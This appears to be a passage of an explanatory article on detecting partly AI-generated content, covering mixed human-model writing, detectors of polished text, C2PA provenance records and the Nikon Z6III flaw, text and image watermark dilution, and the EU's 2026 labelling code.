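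Listeners might do better or worse than this on partial fakes. A single synthetic word gives them much less to judge, but they can compare it directly with the real voice on either side. PartialSpoof would be a poor test, because its random replacements can turn a sentence into nonsense and reveal the edit. LlamaPartialSpoof's sentences mostly make sense. Luong and colleagues checked its clarity with Whisper, a speech recognition model, which got between 2.4% and 5.5% of the words in the partial fakes wrong, depending on the synthesis system. For every system, that was slightly more than in the wholly synthetic versions, so the joins reduce clarity a little, but probably too little for a listener to rely on.

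## Texts written partly by people and partly by language models

Someone may ask a language model to continue an essay, polish a finished draft, or write a first version for them to rewrite. These are ordinary ways to write and need not be deceptive. Most detectors of machine-written text label a text either "human" or "AI", and neither label accurately describes these mixed texts.

### Three ways of sharing the work

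The simplest form is a splice, in which passages by the person and the model alternate, with a definite boundary at each change of author.

In the second form, a person writes a draft and a model polishes it. The model generates the whole passage again, word by word, instead of correcting the draft in place, much as many inpainting tools regenerate a whole picture. If the draft has "most people who borrow from it work all week" and the polished version has "most of its borrowers work during the week", the model generated the word "work" again even though it was already in the draft. The entire sentence combines the person's thought with the model's phrasing, so there is no boundary between human and model text.

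In the third form, a person revises a model's draft. Replacing a whole paragraph creates a boundary between the person's text and the model's, but scattered edits, such as changing a verb or cutting an adjective, don't. The remaining words came from the model, although the person decided to keep them.

Real co-writing mixes these forms. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, asked 99 people to write in an editor that logged every change and let them have a model continue the text or revise a selected passage. The resulting collection, AITDNA, has 362 texts, 95 of them written without a model. The average text had 459 words, about half of them supplied by the model, and authorship switched 23 times, so a stretch by one author averaged about 19 words.

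### Who supplied the content and who supplied the wording

When a text has no boundaries between human and AI passages, some researchers label the whole text by who decided what to say and who chose the words. The labels come from a benchmark called HART. *D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes them as two letters, H for human and A for AI, with the content first and the wording second.

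Suppose Maria wants her local library to open on Saturdays. Her paragraph could come about in four ways:

- **HH:** She writes, "Keep the library open on Saturdays. Most people who borrow from it work all week."
- **HA:** She gives those sentences to a model, which returns, "The library should remain open on Saturdays, as most of its borrowers work during the week."
- **AH:** She asks a model for arguments, picks the one about working borrowers, and puts it in her own words.
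- **AA:** She asks a model for a paragraph on library hours and uses what it returns.

| Label | A verdict of "human" | A verdict of "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Right about content and wording | Wrong about both |
| HA | Right about the content only | Right about the wording only |
| AH | Right about the wording only | Right about the content only |
| AA | Wrong about both | Right about both |

The HH and AH paragraphs could be identical, and so could the HA and AA ones. The labels describe how a text was produced, which a classifier can only estimate from typical differences between the classes.

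HART also turns the four labels into three yes-or-no questions. The answer to "Is any AI involved?" is yes for HA, AH and AA. For "Is the content from AI?" it is yes for AH and AA, and for "Is the text entirely from AI?" it is yes only for AA. Maria's polished paragraph therefore counts as AI text under the first question and as human text under the other two.

### Sorting texts into the four classes

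D2C-Routing, Chen and colleagues' system, has a branch for each of the two original questions. The content branch receives measurements of how people and things recur through the text and how its parts relate to each other. The wording branch receives measurements of vocabulary, rhythm, punctuation and repetition. Both also receive an embedding of the text. Each branch is trained on its own question, and a final layer combines their outputs to choose one of the four labels.

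The researchers trained it on 11,200 HART texts and tested it on 3,200 others. They also reran RACE, the earlier four-class system, on the same texts. The table shows the share of each class that each system found at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| True class | Test texts | RACE | D2C-Routing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH: human content and wording | 800 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| HA: human content, AI wording | 800 | 84.6% | 87.5% |
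| AH: AI content, human wording | 204 | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| AA: AI content and wording | 1,396 | 57.5% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement is on fully machine-written text. The AH class remains the hardest, mainly because of errors in the wording branch. On AH texts, the content branch was right 95% of the time, but the wording branch was right only 64% of the time. It attributed the wording of more than a third of these texts to AI, which makes them look like AA. On actual AA texts, the wording branch was right 99.9% of the time.

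The "human wording" in the AH class may not be entirely human, though. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEALENS* that collections like HART approximate this class with machine texts that people edited or that software rewrote to sound human. Such texts are still largely machine-generated, so some of the wording branch's errors may be due to the labels. The result therefore doesn't show that a person who writes up a model's argument from scratch has a one in three chance of a wrong verdict.

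Training on two separate questions helped, but the choice of measurements for each branch mattered little. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two sets of measurements or assigned them at random, the average share found fell by less than one percentage point. It fell by three points when they removed the separate training.

The average share found also fell from 84% in the main test to between 31% and 68% when the test used a kind of text left out of training, such as news or stories. A plain network without the two branches did better in three of the four cases, though not always by much.

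### Why polished drafts look like AI text

MixSet, a benchmark from 2024, gave early evidence that ordinary detectors fail on mixed text. Dycke and colleagues later reconstructed how much of each MixSet text came from a model and tested whether eight openly available detectors could tell texts that were at least half machine-written from the rest. Their AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. D2C-Routing also did poorly at sorting MixSet texts into the four classes, with an AUC of 0.44, but it classified 85% correctly after training on MixSet examples.

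*DETree* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RealBench, a much larger collection with 16.4 million texts in 1,204 categories. The researchers took human and machine texts from earlier benchmarks and had models polish, paraphrase, extend or translate them. One category is human text polished by Gemini 1.5.

Their detector, DETree, learns how these categories relate:

1. A network learns to give texts from the same category similar embeddings.
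2. The researchers average the embeddings in each category and compare the averages.
3. An algorithm arranges the categories in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches.
4. The network trains again, so that texts close together in the tree also get similar embeddings.
5. For a new text, the detector finds the most similar stored examples and takes a weighted vote of their labels.

In the tree, texts that had gone through the same model and the same kind of edit tended to cluster. He and colleagues then tested three ways of grouping the mixed texts on four benchmarks of human and machine writing. The average F1, a score that penalises both missed machine texts and false alarms, was 97.8% with mixed texts grouped with AI, 97.5% with mixed texts as a separate class, and 96.0% with mixed texts grouped with human writing. They conclude that once a model is involved, even minimally, its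 stylistic traces tend to outweigh the person's.

The differences are small, especially between the first two arrangements. The test shows which grouping makes a better detector of machine text, not who contributed more. A polished draft carries a model's traces throughout because the model generated every word, even if every idea was the person's.

A detector trained to treat mixed texts as AI will give someone who wrote a full draft the same verdict as someone who wrote nothing. Rajendhran and colleagues tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, on human-written essays that a model had edited. It flagged 55% of the essays after minor corrections and 94% after a rewrite that preserved the content. Pangram also has an "AI-assisted" label, which the researchers had to convert to a yes or no, so some of the flagged essays may have been labelled "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-generated".

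A model's draft revised by a person is harder to detect than a person's draft revised by a model. On Beemo, a benchmark of machine texts edited by experts, DETree's AUC was about 0.82 in the basic setting, even with a few labelled examples from the benchmark. It rose to between 0.88 and 0.95 on texts that another language model had edited. According to He and colleagues, the extra editing may strengthen the model's traces.

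### A separate class for polished text

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained a detector to classify passages from mathematical papers as human-written, AI-polished or AI-generated. It works on images of the passages because extracting text from a PDF often garbles the formulas. For the AI-polished class, a model rewrote human passages to make them clearer and more fluent without changing the meaning.

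The detector computes a raw score for each class: z₀ for human, z₁ for generated and z₂ for polished. It first asks whether the passage is human, using

s = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) − z₀

If s reaches a threshold, the passage counts as non-human, and the difference z₁ − z₂ determines whether it is classified as generated or polished. With invented scores of z₀ = 2, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 9, s is about 7 and z₁ − z₂ is −8, so the passage would count as polished if s reached the threshold.

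The researchers set the first threshold so that only one in 20,000 human passages would count as non-human. They set the second so that at most one in 1,000 polished passages would count as generated. The table shows the verdicts on test passages, in per cent.

| True class | Judged human | Judged polished | Judged generated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prose, human | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Prose, polished | 29.3 | 70.6 | 0.1 |
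| Prose, generated | 12.3 | 4.2 | 83.5 |
| Proofs, human | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Proofs, polished | 68.8 | 31.1 | 0.1 |
| Proofs, generated | 15.9 | 4.5 | 79.5 |

With these thresholds, when the detector misclassifies polished text, it almost always labels it as human. The trade-off is that it also labels 12% of generated prose and 16% of generated proofs as human. Polished proofs are harder to detect than polished prose, probably because polishing leaves much of the mathematics unchanged.

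The polished class also worked on peer reviews from another study. On the harder of that study's two sets, SnapJudge classified 55% of polished reviews as human, 44% as polished and 0.4% as generated. The team's earlier detectors, which had only two labels, flagged between 17% and 42% of polished reviews as AI at the same strict false alarm rate.

Two related detectors, which use LaTeX source and extracted text, classified up to 31.1% of passages in recent arXiv papers as AI-generated in a single month, but never more than 1.1% as AI-polished. Huang and colleagues infer that researchers now commonly use models for more than polishing.

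Another possibility is that real polishing doesn't resemble the training examples, which came from a single rewrite with a single instruction. For their own paper, Huang and colleagues drafted most of the main text, had two Claude models polish it, and then revised it again. They also wrote some passages in Chinese for the models to translate. Such a text doesn't exactly match any of the three training classes. Because so few real papers were classified as polished, the team's online demo now groups polished text with human text and reports only AI-generated text as AI.

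### Estimating how much a model changed

Instead of adding classes, a detector can estimate the extent of AI editing. EditLens, an openly available system, trains on a measure that compares the embeddings of the original and the edited text. If d is the cosine distance between them, the degree of editing is

(d − 0.03) / 0.12

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. A distance of 0.09 therefore gives 0.5. MixDetect's measure, described earlier, counts changed words, whereas this one depends on how far the text as a whole has moved in the embedding.

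Computing the measure requires the original text, but the trained detector has to estimate it from the final text alone. Huang and colleagues compared detectors' scores with the measured degree of editing on several collections of texts. The average rank correlation was 0.65 for both the better version of EditLens and SnapJudge, although SnapJudge's two-verdict version had never trained on degrees of editing. Binoculars, an older detector that compares two language models' predictions, averaged 0.42.

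A correlation of 0.65 is useful for studying many texts but weak for judging one. If both quantities followed bell curves, the detector would put about 73% of pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Polished text is much easier to detect when the original is available for comparison. On APT-Eval, D2C-Routing's wording branch scored the polished version higher than its original in 293 of 300 pairs (98%). When a polished text and an original were chosen at random, it scored the polished text higher about 90% of the time. A teacher who has a student's first draft can compare it with the submitted version.

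### Separating ideas from prose

Many policies on AI use focus more on who had the ideas than on who chose the words. IdeaLens, from Rajendhran and colleagues, tries to detect the source of the ideas by removing the prose before classification. A language model reduces the document to an outline, in which each item has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of what the passage claims. For training, another model paraphrases the outline to remove any of the author's remaining phrasing.

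The researchers had no large collection of documents whose ideas were known to come from a person or an AI, so they used about 842,000 web documents that Pangram had labelled human or AI. They assumed that each document's ideas came from the same source as its words. IdeaLens learned to predict Pangram's label from each document's outline. A control system, ProseLens, learned to predict the same labels from the full text.

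The table shows the share of texts that each system flagged as AI.

| Text | Ideas | Wording | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI documents written from full human outlines | Human | AI | 6.8% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Short stories by an AI model | AI | AI | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Stories people wrote from outlines of those AI stories | AI | Human | 68% | 0% | 8% |

IdeaLens and ProseLens used the same labels and underlying model, so the outlines must explain the difference between them. On the essays that Pangram flagged so often, IdeaLens flagged 0.5% after minor corrections and 2.6% after a full rewrite.

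The first row comes from a favourable test, because the human outlines in the prompts were made in the same way as the outlines that IdeaLens classifies, and the prompts told the model to add nothing. IdeaLens therefore received something close to the original human outline. When the prompts gave only a topic, it flagged 95% of the documents, and this rate fell most when the prompts began to include actual content. IdeaLens is therefore unlikely to attribute the ideas to a person who gives a model only a topic and a rough structure.

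The last row is the more realistic test, but it covers only 50 stories, by 17 computer science students and academics, with an uncertainty interval of 54% to 79%. Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens classified as human, 12 contained fantasy or other speculative elements. Their writers had generally followed the outline but added events or details of their own. A system with only two verdicts can't indicate that the ideas in those stories came from both sources.

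IdeaLens also trained only on documents of at least 500 words and does worse on short ones. Maria's two sentences about the library would give it very little to classify.

### Finding the boundaries

Alternating passages do have boundaries. Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation*, describe a common design. A network gives every token (a word or part of a word) one score for "human" and another for "AI". A final layer, called a conditional random field, then chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text. The total for a sequence y is

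S(y) = Σ ψ(yₜ) + Σ φ(yₜ, yₜ₊₁)

where ψ is the score for giving token t its label and φ is the score for having two particular labels next to each other. Training usually makes φ higher when neighbouring labels agree, which stops the labels from flickering between "human" and "AI" at every word.

This smoothing can also make the classifier miss a short insertion. Suppose φ is 0.5 when neighbours agree and −0.5 when they differ. Marking an AI passage in the middle of human text adds two changes of label, which lowers the total by 2. If each word in the passage favours "AI" by 0.2, the passage needs more than ten words before marking it raises the total.

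Short passages also contain less evidence. Suppose machine and human words differ on some measure by an average of 0.2, and single words vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the words were independent, a threshold halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 2% of 400-word passages but 33% of 19-word ones. The same effect appears in whole texts. D2C-Routing found, on average, 89% of its target classes among the longest quarter of the HART test texts and 69% among the shortest quarter.

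The usual test texts are easier than real co-written ones. Dycke and colleagues count fewer than three boundaries per text in one collection built for boundary detection, compared with 23 in AITDNA. People struggle to find even a single boundary. Participants in an earlier experiment, cited by Sai Teja and colleagues, found the only boundary in a text 23.4% of the time.

One common score for this task takes a system's three best guesses at the boundaries and divides twice the number of correct guesses by the number of guesses plus the number of real boundaries. A text with one boundary can therefore score at most 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, even if the first guess is exactly right.

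Accuracy per token, by contrast, can greatly overstate how well a system finds AI passages. Suppose a model wrote one 150-word passage and five two-word fragments of a 460-word text. A system that finds the long passage but misses all the fragments labels 98% of the words correctly but finds only one of six AI passages. Sai Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in *DAMASHA*. Their best system labelled 98.3% of tokens correctly but matched only 46% of AI passages, although a match required an intersection over union of just 0.3. Many of their texts contained deliberate misspellings and other alterations, so neither figure applies directly to ordinary writing.

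### What should count as AI text?

In August 2026 the detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the *Journal*'s editorial page editor defended him by saying that what matters is whether a piece reflects its author's original argument. That defence is compatible with Pangram's verdict, which was about the wording rather than the ideas.

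Researchers disagree in much the same way. For example, He and colleagues prefer to group mixed text with AI text because it resembles AI text. This rule is practical because a detector can apply it using only the finished text. Huang and colleagues gave polished text its own class because many settings allow polishing, including some conferences that let reviewers polish their reviews. The purpose of the writing also matters. A language teacher marking a student's prose has more reason to object to polishing than an editor who wants an original argument.

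Dycke and colleagues argue that no single definition of AI-written text suits every use, and that researchers should state which one they are testing. Of the seven definitions they describe, three depend only on how much a model wrote, judged by document, passage or sentence. Two depend on what the model did. One of these counts only AI sentences whose content breaks a policy, and the other counts only those that came from a prohibited request. The sixth depends on whether the text resembles human writing in general, and the seventh on whether it resembles the supposed author's earlier writing.

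Whether model-polished text counts as human or AI can change a detector's error rate even when its output stays the same. For example, a person might write seven sentences of a ten-sentence essay and have a model polish three of them, with the model generating both the ideas and the wording of the other three. A detector flags the six sentences that the model polished or generated. If polished sentences count as AI text, the detector has no false alarms. If they count as human, it has wrongly flagged three of the seven human sentences, a false alarm rate of 43%.

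The next table shows the false alarm rates of two commercial detectors on AITDNA under four of the definitions.

| What counts as AI text | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---:|---:|
| A document at least half written by AI | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| A sentence at least half written by AI | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| An AI sentence that answers the task or supplies a key idea | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| An AI sentence from a request for more than polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% |

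Dycke and colleagues counted a verdict of "mixed" as "AI". Under the first definition, a document that is 30% machine-written counts as human, so correctly calling it mixed would count as a false alarm. Even the first row therefore doesn't mean that Pangram would flag 15.5% of people who wrote without help.

The last row is also hard to reconcile with the second. GPTZero's F1 in the last row was only 0.26, and since about 40% of the sentences broke the polishing rule, it must have missed most of them. Yet its results in the second row imply that it caught almost 90% of all AI sentences, which include the ones that broke the rule. Something other than the definition must have changed between the two tests, so the size of the increase in false alarms is uncertain, though an increase is expected from the ten-sentence example.

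The eight open detectors in the study have badly placed thresholds, an older problem. One of them, Log Rank, ranked documents fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 under the half-or-more definition, but flagged 98.6% of the documents that counted as human.

Results also depend on the cut-off, the share of machine writing above which a whole document counts as AI text. A text that is 40% machine-written counts as AI text if the cut-off is 10% and as human text if it is 50%. When Dycke and colleagues moved the cut-off between those two values, the F1 of one standard detector changed by at least 0.07 on every collection, and by up to 0.8 on one where most texts contain little machine writing.

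The ranking also depends on the definition. The table below gives AUCs that He and colleagues report for HART's three questions. Log-perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a low value suggests machine writing.

| Method | Any AI involved? | Content from AI? | Entirely from AI? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-perplexity | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Binoculars | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
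| DETree | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.988 |

Log-perplexity indicates reasonably well whether a text is entirely machine-written, but it is useless for telling where the content came from. Polishing makes a person's ideas more predictable to a language model, and rewording makes a model's ideas less predictable, so mixed texts can be misclassified. DETree does well on all three questions, but it classified these texts by comparing them with labelled examples from the same benchmark. Before using it, a school or publisher would have to collect such examples from its own writers and record how each one was written.

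## Signed origin records and watermarks on composite files

A detector has to infer a file's history from its content, but whoever makes the file can record that history at the time, either in a signed record attached to the file or in a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. A signed record suits composites because it can list several sources, although it is easily lost. A watermark is harder to separate from the content, but it becomes harder to detect when only part of the content carries it.

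### How a C2PA manifest works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which calls its record a manifest. A camera or editing program creates one in four steps:

1. It computes a hash of the file, a short code calculated from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte gives a different hash. According to imgkey's *C2PA manifest structure*, an unofficial guide, the calculation leaves out the manifest, so attaching the manifest doesn't change the result.
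2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. One contains the hash, and another lists the actions performed, such as cropping. Others can describe the camera or name the source files, which C2PA calls ingredients.
3. It hashes each assertion and collects these hashes in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. An attached certificate identifies the key's owner, such as a camera maker.

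Anyone can check the signature without the private key. If someone later deletes an entry from the list of actions, the list no longer matches its hash in the claim, and updating that hash invalidates the signature. Verification software also checks the time stamp, the certificate's revocation status, and the manifests of any ingredients.

The hash also fails after harmless changes. A website that recompresses a photograph changes its bytes, even if nobody can see the difference, and many websites remove the manifest. A manifest can therefore also contain a soft binding, which is a watermark identifier or a fingerprint of the picture's general appearance. Software can use it to find the manifest again. But a fingerprint that still matches after recompression may also match after a small local edit, so a match doesn't show that the picture is unaltered.

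### A photograph with a generated sky

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a church with a camera that signs its files, then uses an editing program to replace the grey sky with a generated sunset. The finished file would contain two manifests:

| | Camera's manifest | Editing program's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Camera maker | Software company |
| File covered by the hash | Original photograph | Edited photograph |
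| Actions | Captured the picture | Opened the photograph, generated a new sky |
| Ingredients | None | Original photograph, with the camera's manifest |
| Source type | Camera capture | Edited using generative AI |

The source type is a standard term from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC's *Media Topic NewsCodes* (2024) offer several terms for composites:

- **compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia** is for pictures edited with a generative model, for example by inpainting. It fits the church photograph.
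- **compositeSynthetic** is for a mix of elements of which at least one is generated. It would fit if the photographer had generated the sunset separately and pasted it in, and both files would then be ingredients.
- **compositeCapture** is for a mix of elements that are all captures of real life, such as two photographs joined together.
- **composite** is for a mix whose elements may or may not be generated.

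The IPTC terms for synthetic composites and inpainting overlap, since an inpainted photograph also contains a generated element. IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* explains that the inpainting term is for cases where "synthetic composite" isn't specific enough. Neither term shows which pixels are generated, or whether the program pasted a generated region into the original or regenerated the whole picture, a difference that strongly affects detectors of edited pictures.

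The ingredient entry helps more because anyone who obtains the original photograph can confirm from its hash that it is the right file and compare it with the edited one pixel by pixel.

The camera's signature covers the church in this picture, but if the photographer had downloaded the sunset from a website that removes manifests, the editing program could list it only as a file with no signed history. The editing program's signature would show that the program used the file, but not where the file came from.

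### The Nikon Z6 III incident

In August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for the Z6III, its first product to support its C2PA-compatible Authenticity Service. Nikon offered the service mainly to media organisations and suspended it on 5 September, confirming an issue without describing it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), the suspension was almost certainly related to a discovery by Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner. He had found that the camera's multiple-exposure function, which merges several pictures into one, could combine signed and unsigned photographs in a single authenticated file.

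Horshack later had the camera sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, and the picture passed validation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign pictures.

Nikon then said it would revoke all the C2PA certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But revocation works only if the checking software looks for it, and heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that other verification sites continued to accept the false pictures. Revocation also affects honest photographers, because signatures from a revoked certificate are the same on real and false pictures. The service was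 still paused while Nikon worked on a fix at the time of Digital Camera World's report, so a newsroom that receives a signed Nikon picture should check the service's current status with the company.

The camera signed the pug image with its own key and the hash matched the file, so nobody had to forge a signature. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should cover whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, but not whether the provenance data is good or bad. A valid signature therefore shows that a particular device or program produced the record, and the record is only as reliable as the process that produced it.

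A multiple exposure is a blend, so the hash of the finished picture can't be used to tell its sources apart. Listing every exposure as an ingredient would help, because an exposure without a signed history would then stand out. Even so, a camera that works perfectly would still sign a photo of a false picture shown on a good screen.

### How human writing dilutes a text watermark

Plain text has nowhere to attach a manifest, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark developed at Meta. It builds on Gumbel-max, a 2023 scheme in which a secret key replaces the random choice a language model normally makes between possible next tokens.

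The key and the few tokens before the current position determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token v. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. If the model gives v a probability of pᵥ, the program chooses the token with the highest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

Suppose two words are equally likely and have R values of 0.9 and 0.4. Squaring these gives 0.81 and 0.16, so the first word is chosen. If the model instead gives the first word a probability of 10% and the second 90%, the results are about 0.35 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the second is chosen despite its low R. Averaged over all keys, each word still appears with its original probability, but the chosen words tend to have high R values.

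A detector with the key recomputes R for each of the n tokens in a text and calculates

S = −Σ ln(1 − Rₜ)

In unmarked text each term averages 1, so S has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √n. (Its exact distribution is a gamma distribution, which gives the probability of a score that high by chance, known as the p-value.) In marked text, each term has a higher average, μ. If only w of the n tokens are marked, the expected score is this many standard deviations above the unmarked average:

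z = w(μ − 1) / √n

The next table shows the effect of inserting 400 marked tokens into human texts of increasing length, with μ = 1.4 as an illustrative value. The marked tokens always raise the expected score by 160, but the random variation increases with the length of the text.

| Tokens in the text | Marked share | Standard deviation | z | p-value at the expected score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
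| 400 | 100% | 20 | 8.0 | below one in a trillion |
| 1,600 | 25% | 40 | 4.0 | 0.00005 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 63 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 110 | 1.5 | 0.07 |

At 12,000 tokens, about one unmarked text in 14 would score as high. Sander and colleagues found a similar result when they inserted 400-token marked answers into unmarked Wikipedia text. Once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, testing all of it no longer gave a p-value below 0.01.

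The mark also depends on how much choice the model had. Sander and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected score of a fully marked text:

n + (π²/6 − 1)H

where H measures the model's uncertainty, added up over the text. If the model is certain of every word, H is 0 and the limit is n, the same as for unmarked text. A model that only corrects the spelling in a person's draft has few real choices, so its output should carry a weak mark even though it generated every word. A thorough rewrite should carry a stronger one.

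Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts even without dilution by unmarked text. In a five-language test with answers averaging about 150 tokens, the TextSeal detector found 63% of watermarked answers at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Finding the marked passage

A detector can avoid much of the dilution by testing parts of a document separately. TextSeal's detector uses overlapping windows whose lengths double from a minimum of 50 tokens. A 12,000-token document has roughly 4 × 12,000 / 50 = 960 such windows. Each window adds another chance of a false alarm, so the detector multiplies the lowest window p-value by the number of windows. It multiplies by a further 3 because it also tests the whole text and combinations of windows, then reports the best of the three results.

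Suppose μ = 1.4 and the best window is 400 tokens long but contains only 300 of the marked tokens. Its expected score is 520, compared with 400 for unmarked text, which gives a p-value of about 0.00000002. Both corrections raise this to about 0.00005, compared with 0.07 for the whole document. In the experiment, the corrected p-value also stayed below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens.

The search works less well when the marked text is scattered. Sander and colleagues split the 400 tokens into equal fragments within an 8,000-token document. The detector still found the watermark with three fragments but failed with five, each about 80 tokens long. In Dycke and colleagues' co-written texts, the stretches by one author are much shorter. A test of the whole text might detect a watermark in such cases, but it couldn't show which words were marked.

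Editing can damage the mark on more words than were changed. In TextSeal's tests, R depended on the three preceding tokens, so replacing one token also gives the detector the wrong R values for the next three. If a person replaces every tenth token, 40% of the text loses its mark. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) proposes a faster search for marked segments and extends each segment leftward to account for this effect at the edges.

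*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) studies how to estimate how much of a text is watermarked. This is a separate question from whether the text contains a watermark and which tokens are marked, and a score alone can't answer it. For example, a 1,600-token text with a score of 1,760 is 160 above the score expected without a watermark. That excess fits 400 marked tokens if they average 1.4 each, or 800 if they average 1.2, and the average depends on how predictable the text was to the model.

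*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) tests each token separately and derives different limits for detecting a watermark, finding marked tokens and classifying every token. TextSeal also separates these tasks. Once its detector is confident that a document contains a watermark, it stops correcting for multiple tests and highlights tokens using a moving average of their scores. This recovers shorter fragments, but the low false alarm rate applies to the verdict on the document, not to each highlighted sentence.

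### Watermarks on partly edited pictures

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what partial edits do to an image watermark. In a simple scheme, a program adds a faint secret pattern across the picture, and a detector measures how well the pixels match it. The signal grows with the marked area, while the random variation grows with the square root of the area tested. If a fully marked picture scores z standard deviations above chance, a picture with only a share f marked scores

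fz when the detector tests the whole picture

√f · z when it tests only the marked region

If a fully marked picture has a score of z = 50, blurring a face that covers 4% of it lowers the score only to 48. But if the only marked part is a generated region covering 4% of a real photograph, the whole picture scores 2, which is easy to reach by chance. Testing only that region would give 10, high enough to remain significant after a search through thousands of regions. These numbers illustrate only the effect of area, because many real image watermarks use trained networks, and cropping or resizing can misalign the pattern.

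The parts of an image that carry a watermark depend on when the editing tool adds it. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks added during generation from those added to finished content. For example, an inpainting tool might generate a new sky for a photo of a church, then restore the original pixels everywhere else. A watermark added during generation would survive only in the sky, where it is harder to detect but shows which part the model made. A watermark added at the end would cover the whole picture, including the real church, making it easier to detect but leaving the generated part unidentified.

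### What the EU requires for partly altered content

The code is a voluntary guide to the marking and labelling duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. In its first section, providers, the companies that supply generative systems, commit to marking content that is "AI-generated or manipulated", so a photograph with a new sky needs a mark, as a wholly generated picture does. Pictures, sound and video generally need both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

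Providers don't have to record the details that would separate the two kinds of content. The code encourages them to add the type of edit, such as "object removal", to the metadata. Their detection tools may also report what share of the content the system changed, and where.

The second section covers deployers, who use these systems to produce content. They must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and here the code does distinguish fully generated content from partially modified content. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes three optional icons: a basic icon, one for "Fully AI-Generated" content, and one for "Partially AI-Modified" content, meaning existing human-made material altered with AI. The law firm Philip Lee gives the example of a real photograph of an empty apartment that someone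 furnishes using AI. A generated street scene with a real person's photograph pasted into it fits neither specific icon neatly, so the basic one would be the safer choice.

Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that don't substantially alter the input. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. The boundary will be hardest to draw for polished text, because the same request to improve a draft can produce a few corrections or a complete rewrite.

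The rules are new, and some systems don't have to comply yet:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Publication of the final code |
| 8–9 July 2026 | Positive assessments by the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states |
| 20 July 2026 | Commission approval of the content of its guidelines on Article 50 |
| 2 August 2026 | Marking and labelling duties begin to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the transition period for systems already on the market before 2 August |
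| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for signatories to make their watermark detectors work together |

The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and its list has since grown to 266. The signatories of the first section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that signing isn't a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate whether a signatory's marks work.

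The code also lets providers add detectors that look for traces of generation in content whose marks have been removed, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged such detectors not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Providers must try to preserve metadata already present in the files their systems edit. The code only encourages online platforms, where much of the loss happens, to preserve it.

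### When there is no record

A missing record or watermark doesn't prove that a file is genuine or fake. A real photograph may come from a camera that doesn't sign its files. A generated region may come from a tool that doesn't add watermarks, or its watermark may have been too weak to survive. Some misleading composites are made without generative AI, such as a morph produced by averaging pixels or a recording with the word "not" cut out.

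A missing AI mark is stronger evidence that a picture is genuine when marks survive more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are composites with a generated region, and the other 900 are genuine and never carry an AI mark. If marks survive on 60 of the composites, 40 of the 940 unmarked pictures are composites, or 4.3%, compared with 10% of all the pictures. If marks survive on only 20, the share is 8.2%, so a missing mark provides little information.

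A missing record means more where the rules require one. If a passport office accepts only signed files sent directly by authorised photographers, an unsigned file has bypassed the procedure, and the office can reject it without deciding whether the photograph is a morph.
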